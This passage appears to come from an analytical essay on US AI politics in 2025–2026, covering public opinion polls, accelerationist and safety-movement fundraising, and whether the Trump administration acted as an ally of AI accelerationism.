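| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Almost all the change in the share of Americans concerned about AI came between 2022 and 2023, after ChatGPT's release and before Trump returned to office. Since then the share has stayed within two percentage points, too small a change to attribute to anyone. Two years of warnings and official optimism made the country as a whole neither more worried about AI nor keener on it. Wider use of AI did not reduce concern either. About half of adults now use AI chatbots, up from a third in 2024, according to Pew Research Center (2026).

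Opinion has shifted within some groups more than the overall figure shows. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026) reports that concern is rising among young adults, partly because they expect AI to take jobs. The parties have also converged. Republicans had been the more worried party since 2021, but in June 2025, 50 per cent of Republicans and 51 per cent of Democrats were more concerned than excited, according to Pew figures reposted in *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026). This may be because some Republicans became less worried, and some Democrats more worried, once Trump took up AI as a cause.

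Politicians have divided more than voters have. *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) describes a Newsweek scorecard that rates members of Congress from one (sceptics) to five (boosters). On data centres, Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. The article also cites a CNN poll from September 2026 in which over 75 per cent of respondents had fears about AI's growth. But a single poll cannot show a trend, and Pew's question does not mention catastrophe or regulation, the subjects on which the two camps disagree.

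### Organisations

A fair comparison of organisational strength would need each side's staff, members and budget for every year. American non-profits report their finances long after the year ends, so complete figures for 2026 do not exist yet. Companies also do not publish how much of their lobbying concerns AI rules.

The available evidence suggests that both camps grew. Neither had a national campaign network at the end of 2024, but both did a year later. Laschever and Meyer's gun study tied lasting growth to steady revenue, and by that standard both networks look fragile. Three households provided most of Leading the Future's disclosed money, and Public First relies heavily on Anthropic, its employees and donors it does not name. But investors and companies will have a commercial reason to oppose AI rules for as long as the industry exists, while the safety movement's money depends more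 on whether Anthropic stays wealthy and concerned about AI's risks.

### What would have happened anyway

Accelerationists had allies in office when these changes happened, but those allies may not have caused them. Four other factors could have produced many of the same changes.

Ordinary Republican deregulation explains the opening months best. Trump promised to cancel the 2023 order before Sacks raised any money for him. In February 2019, three years before anyone used the name e/acc, he had already signed an order on maintaining American leadership in AI, and his budget office later told agencies to avoid rules that would needlessly hold the technology back. Even without accelerationists in office, he would almost certainly have ended the reporting duty, and he would have sped up permits for data centres and attacked "woke" AI, though the follow-up might well have been slower. But ordinary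 deregulation explains the campaign against state AI laws poorly, since seventeen Republican governors objected to the campaign on grounds that conservatives normally respect.

Competition with China explains less of the administration's AI policy than it seems to. DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, the day Trump revoked the 2023 order, but he had announced that decision thirteen months earlier, so the release cannot have caused it. The release probably added urgency to the AI Action Plan, which would have covered energy, chip factories and tests of Chinese models whoever drafted it. Rivalry with China should have led to tighter chip controls, and the officials most worried about China asked for them, but Trump allowed sales of the H20 and then of the much stronger H200. An administration with the same fear of China but without Sacks would probably have kept the H20 restrictions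 for longer, though Nvidia's other contacts and Trump's liking for a share of the revenue might eventually have led to the same deal.

The effect of industry money is harder to separate from that of the alliance, because Sacks was a fundraiser before he became an official. The Brennan Center (2025), which campaigns for limits on money in politics, wrote that much of the AI Action Plan echoed industry lobbyists' talking points. It also noted that MAGA Inc., the main super PAC supporting Trump, raised $200 million in the eight months after his re-election, almost all from people who gave at least $1 million. Companies had helped defeat California's 2024 bill without an ally in the White House, and they would have kept lobbying under any president. The new AI super PACs, however, cannot explain the policies of early 2025. Leading the Future, for example, launched a month after the Action Plan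 came out.

Companies also lost on several issues where they should have won if their money were the main cause. They did not get the moratorium on state laws, and the plan contained nothing on copyright, although both OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz had asked for provisions on it. Companies also disagreed with each other about chip exports and, later, about reviews of new models. Industry money therefore explains the government's general preference for fewer rules better than its choice of particular rules.

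Rising AI capability explains most of the turn toward government oversight in 2026. Claude Mythos would have found the same software flaws under any president, and a Treasury secretary would have had the same reason to call the banks. Without accelerationist allies, the government would probably have begun its review on 21 May and had 90 days with each model instead of 30. Rising capability can't explain the loosening of AI policy in 2025, because models were improving quickly then too.

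The evidence that the alliance made a difference is strongest in three episodes whose outcomes these four causes don't predict. Sacks was in the Oval Office when Trump cleared the H20 sales in July 2025. He argued repeatedly for a federal challenge to state AI laws before Trump ordered one that December. And he spoke to Trump shortly before the president called off the signing in May 2026. None of the three had a large, lasting effect. Beijing discouraged purchases of the H20, the order on state laws had modest results in its first year, and Trump signed a weaker version of the review twelve days after cancelling the first. The alliance's largest victory was the end of federal reporting, which accelerationists probably needed the least help to win.

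Even small effects on timing and wording can matter. Sacks's allies helped keep the review voluntary, which makes it worth much less to the safety movement than a mandatory one. Official hostility may also have discouraged proposals that nobody wrote down, which can't be counted.

### Was the administration an ally?

The administration may have been mainly pursuing national power, serving particular companies, or acting on the president's wishes at the time. None of these explanations strictly contradicts the label "ally of accelerationism", which does not depend on motives, but each implies something different about when the administration's help would stop.

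The pursuit of national power is the explanation that fits the most evidence. It accounts for the administration's policies on energy and data centres, its testing of Chinese models, its promotion of American exports and its review of models that are good at hacking. It also explains why the administration accepted some delay once moving fast seemed to endanger banks and government networks. The sale of H200 chips to China is the obvious exception. Sacks defended such sales as patriotic, but many officials who cared just as much about national power disagreed.

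Nvidia benefited greatly from chip policy, which gives some support to the idea that the administration served particular firms. But Nvidia did not get everything it wanted, Microsoft and Amazon lost the fight over the GAIN AI Act, and the administration tried to drive Anthropic out of government work altogether. If the administration was serving firms, it was those whose leaders got on with Trump, which is close to the third description.

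The president's preferences explain the abrupt moments well, such as the cancelled signing, the revenue shares and a friendly dinner with a man whose company he had called "radical left". But they are too easy as a general explanation, because any decision can be described as what Trump wanted. This explanation also overlooks how steady some of the policy was. From January 2025 to December 2026, under two AI czars and through a security scare, the administration never imposed a binding safety duty on developers.

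Trump also made decisions that a committed accelerationist would not have made. In September 2025 he put a $100,000 fee on new H-1B visas, which technology companies use to hire skilled foreigners. His ban on Anthropic's Claude took a leading model away from federal agencies, and groups that promote faster technological progress supported Anthropic in court.

The Trump administration was an ally of AI accelerationism only in a narrow sense. It reliably opposed mandatory rules for AI developers, but it was divided on chip exports and closer to an opponent on immigration.

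### The three predictions

The theory of political opportunity predicted that accelerationists would gain most where the president could act alone, and they did. Orders, speeches and appointments came within weeks. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposed moratorium on state AI laws, so those laws survived. This is a fairly weak test, because the same pattern would appear with any interest group that had an ally in the White House, or with a president who deregulated without a movement behind him. The result is better evidence for the theory's account of American institutions than for the importance of accelerationists.

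Safety advocates mobilised, as the theory predicted the disfavoured side would. They formed a campaign network and worked with populists and state legislators. Public First Action said it had raised $20 million in the last ten days of June 2026 alone, which its organisers attributed to a backlash against super PACs that attacked supporters of regulation, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Dated donations are better evidence of a backlash, because fundraisers have an interest in saying that donors are angry. Citation Needed's *Public First* lists four Anthropic employees who gave about $2.1 million between 8 and 11 June, shortly before the New York primary. On 12 June the lead committee moved $2 million to the committee supporting Bores.

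The hostility that set off this mobilisation came mostly from outside the government. Citation Needed describes Public First as a response to Leading the Future, not to Sacks or Trump. The donors could give so much because Anthropic had become enormously valuable, which had nothing to do with that hostility. Concern in Pew's polls stayed flat, so the people who mobilised were mainly donors and professionals. At most, the evidence supports the claim that specific fights affected when these people gave, while the growth of AI both alarmed them and provided the money.

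Mobilisation has brought the movement only a little influence so far. One possible example is in Utah, where Public First spent almost $1 million to support Celeste Maloy, a Republican who later helped outline the SAFE AI Act. She may have already favoured safety rules, in which case the money helped keep an existing ally in Congress.

Accelerationists' behaviour fits the theory less well. Going by Meyer's research on nuclear weapons, they should have been quiet under a friendly president, but they built the biggest campaign fund in their history. The threat of state regulation probably explains this. Leading the Future launched eight weeks after the Senate rejected the moratorium, and its first targets included New York and California, whose legislatures Trump could not control.

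The last prediction was that support would weaken when the administration's interests diverged from the movement's. A rival interest did come first, since Bessent and Powell warned the banks about Mythos before the White House had drafted an order. But support weakened much less than it might have. Trump kept every new measure voluntary through the Mythos scare, the break-ins by AI agents and a run of bad polls.

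Republicans then lost Congress. A president's party usually loses seats at midterm elections, so AI may have played little part, and one month is too short to judge the response. On 3 December the White House announced its first deadlines since the vote, and they were still for voluntary pledges. Under the test set at the start, policy that holds through a scare and an electoral loss points to the influence of movement members in office, but the most important of them had left his White House post more than eight months earlier. Trump and his remaining officials seem to have preferred voluntary measures for their own reasons.
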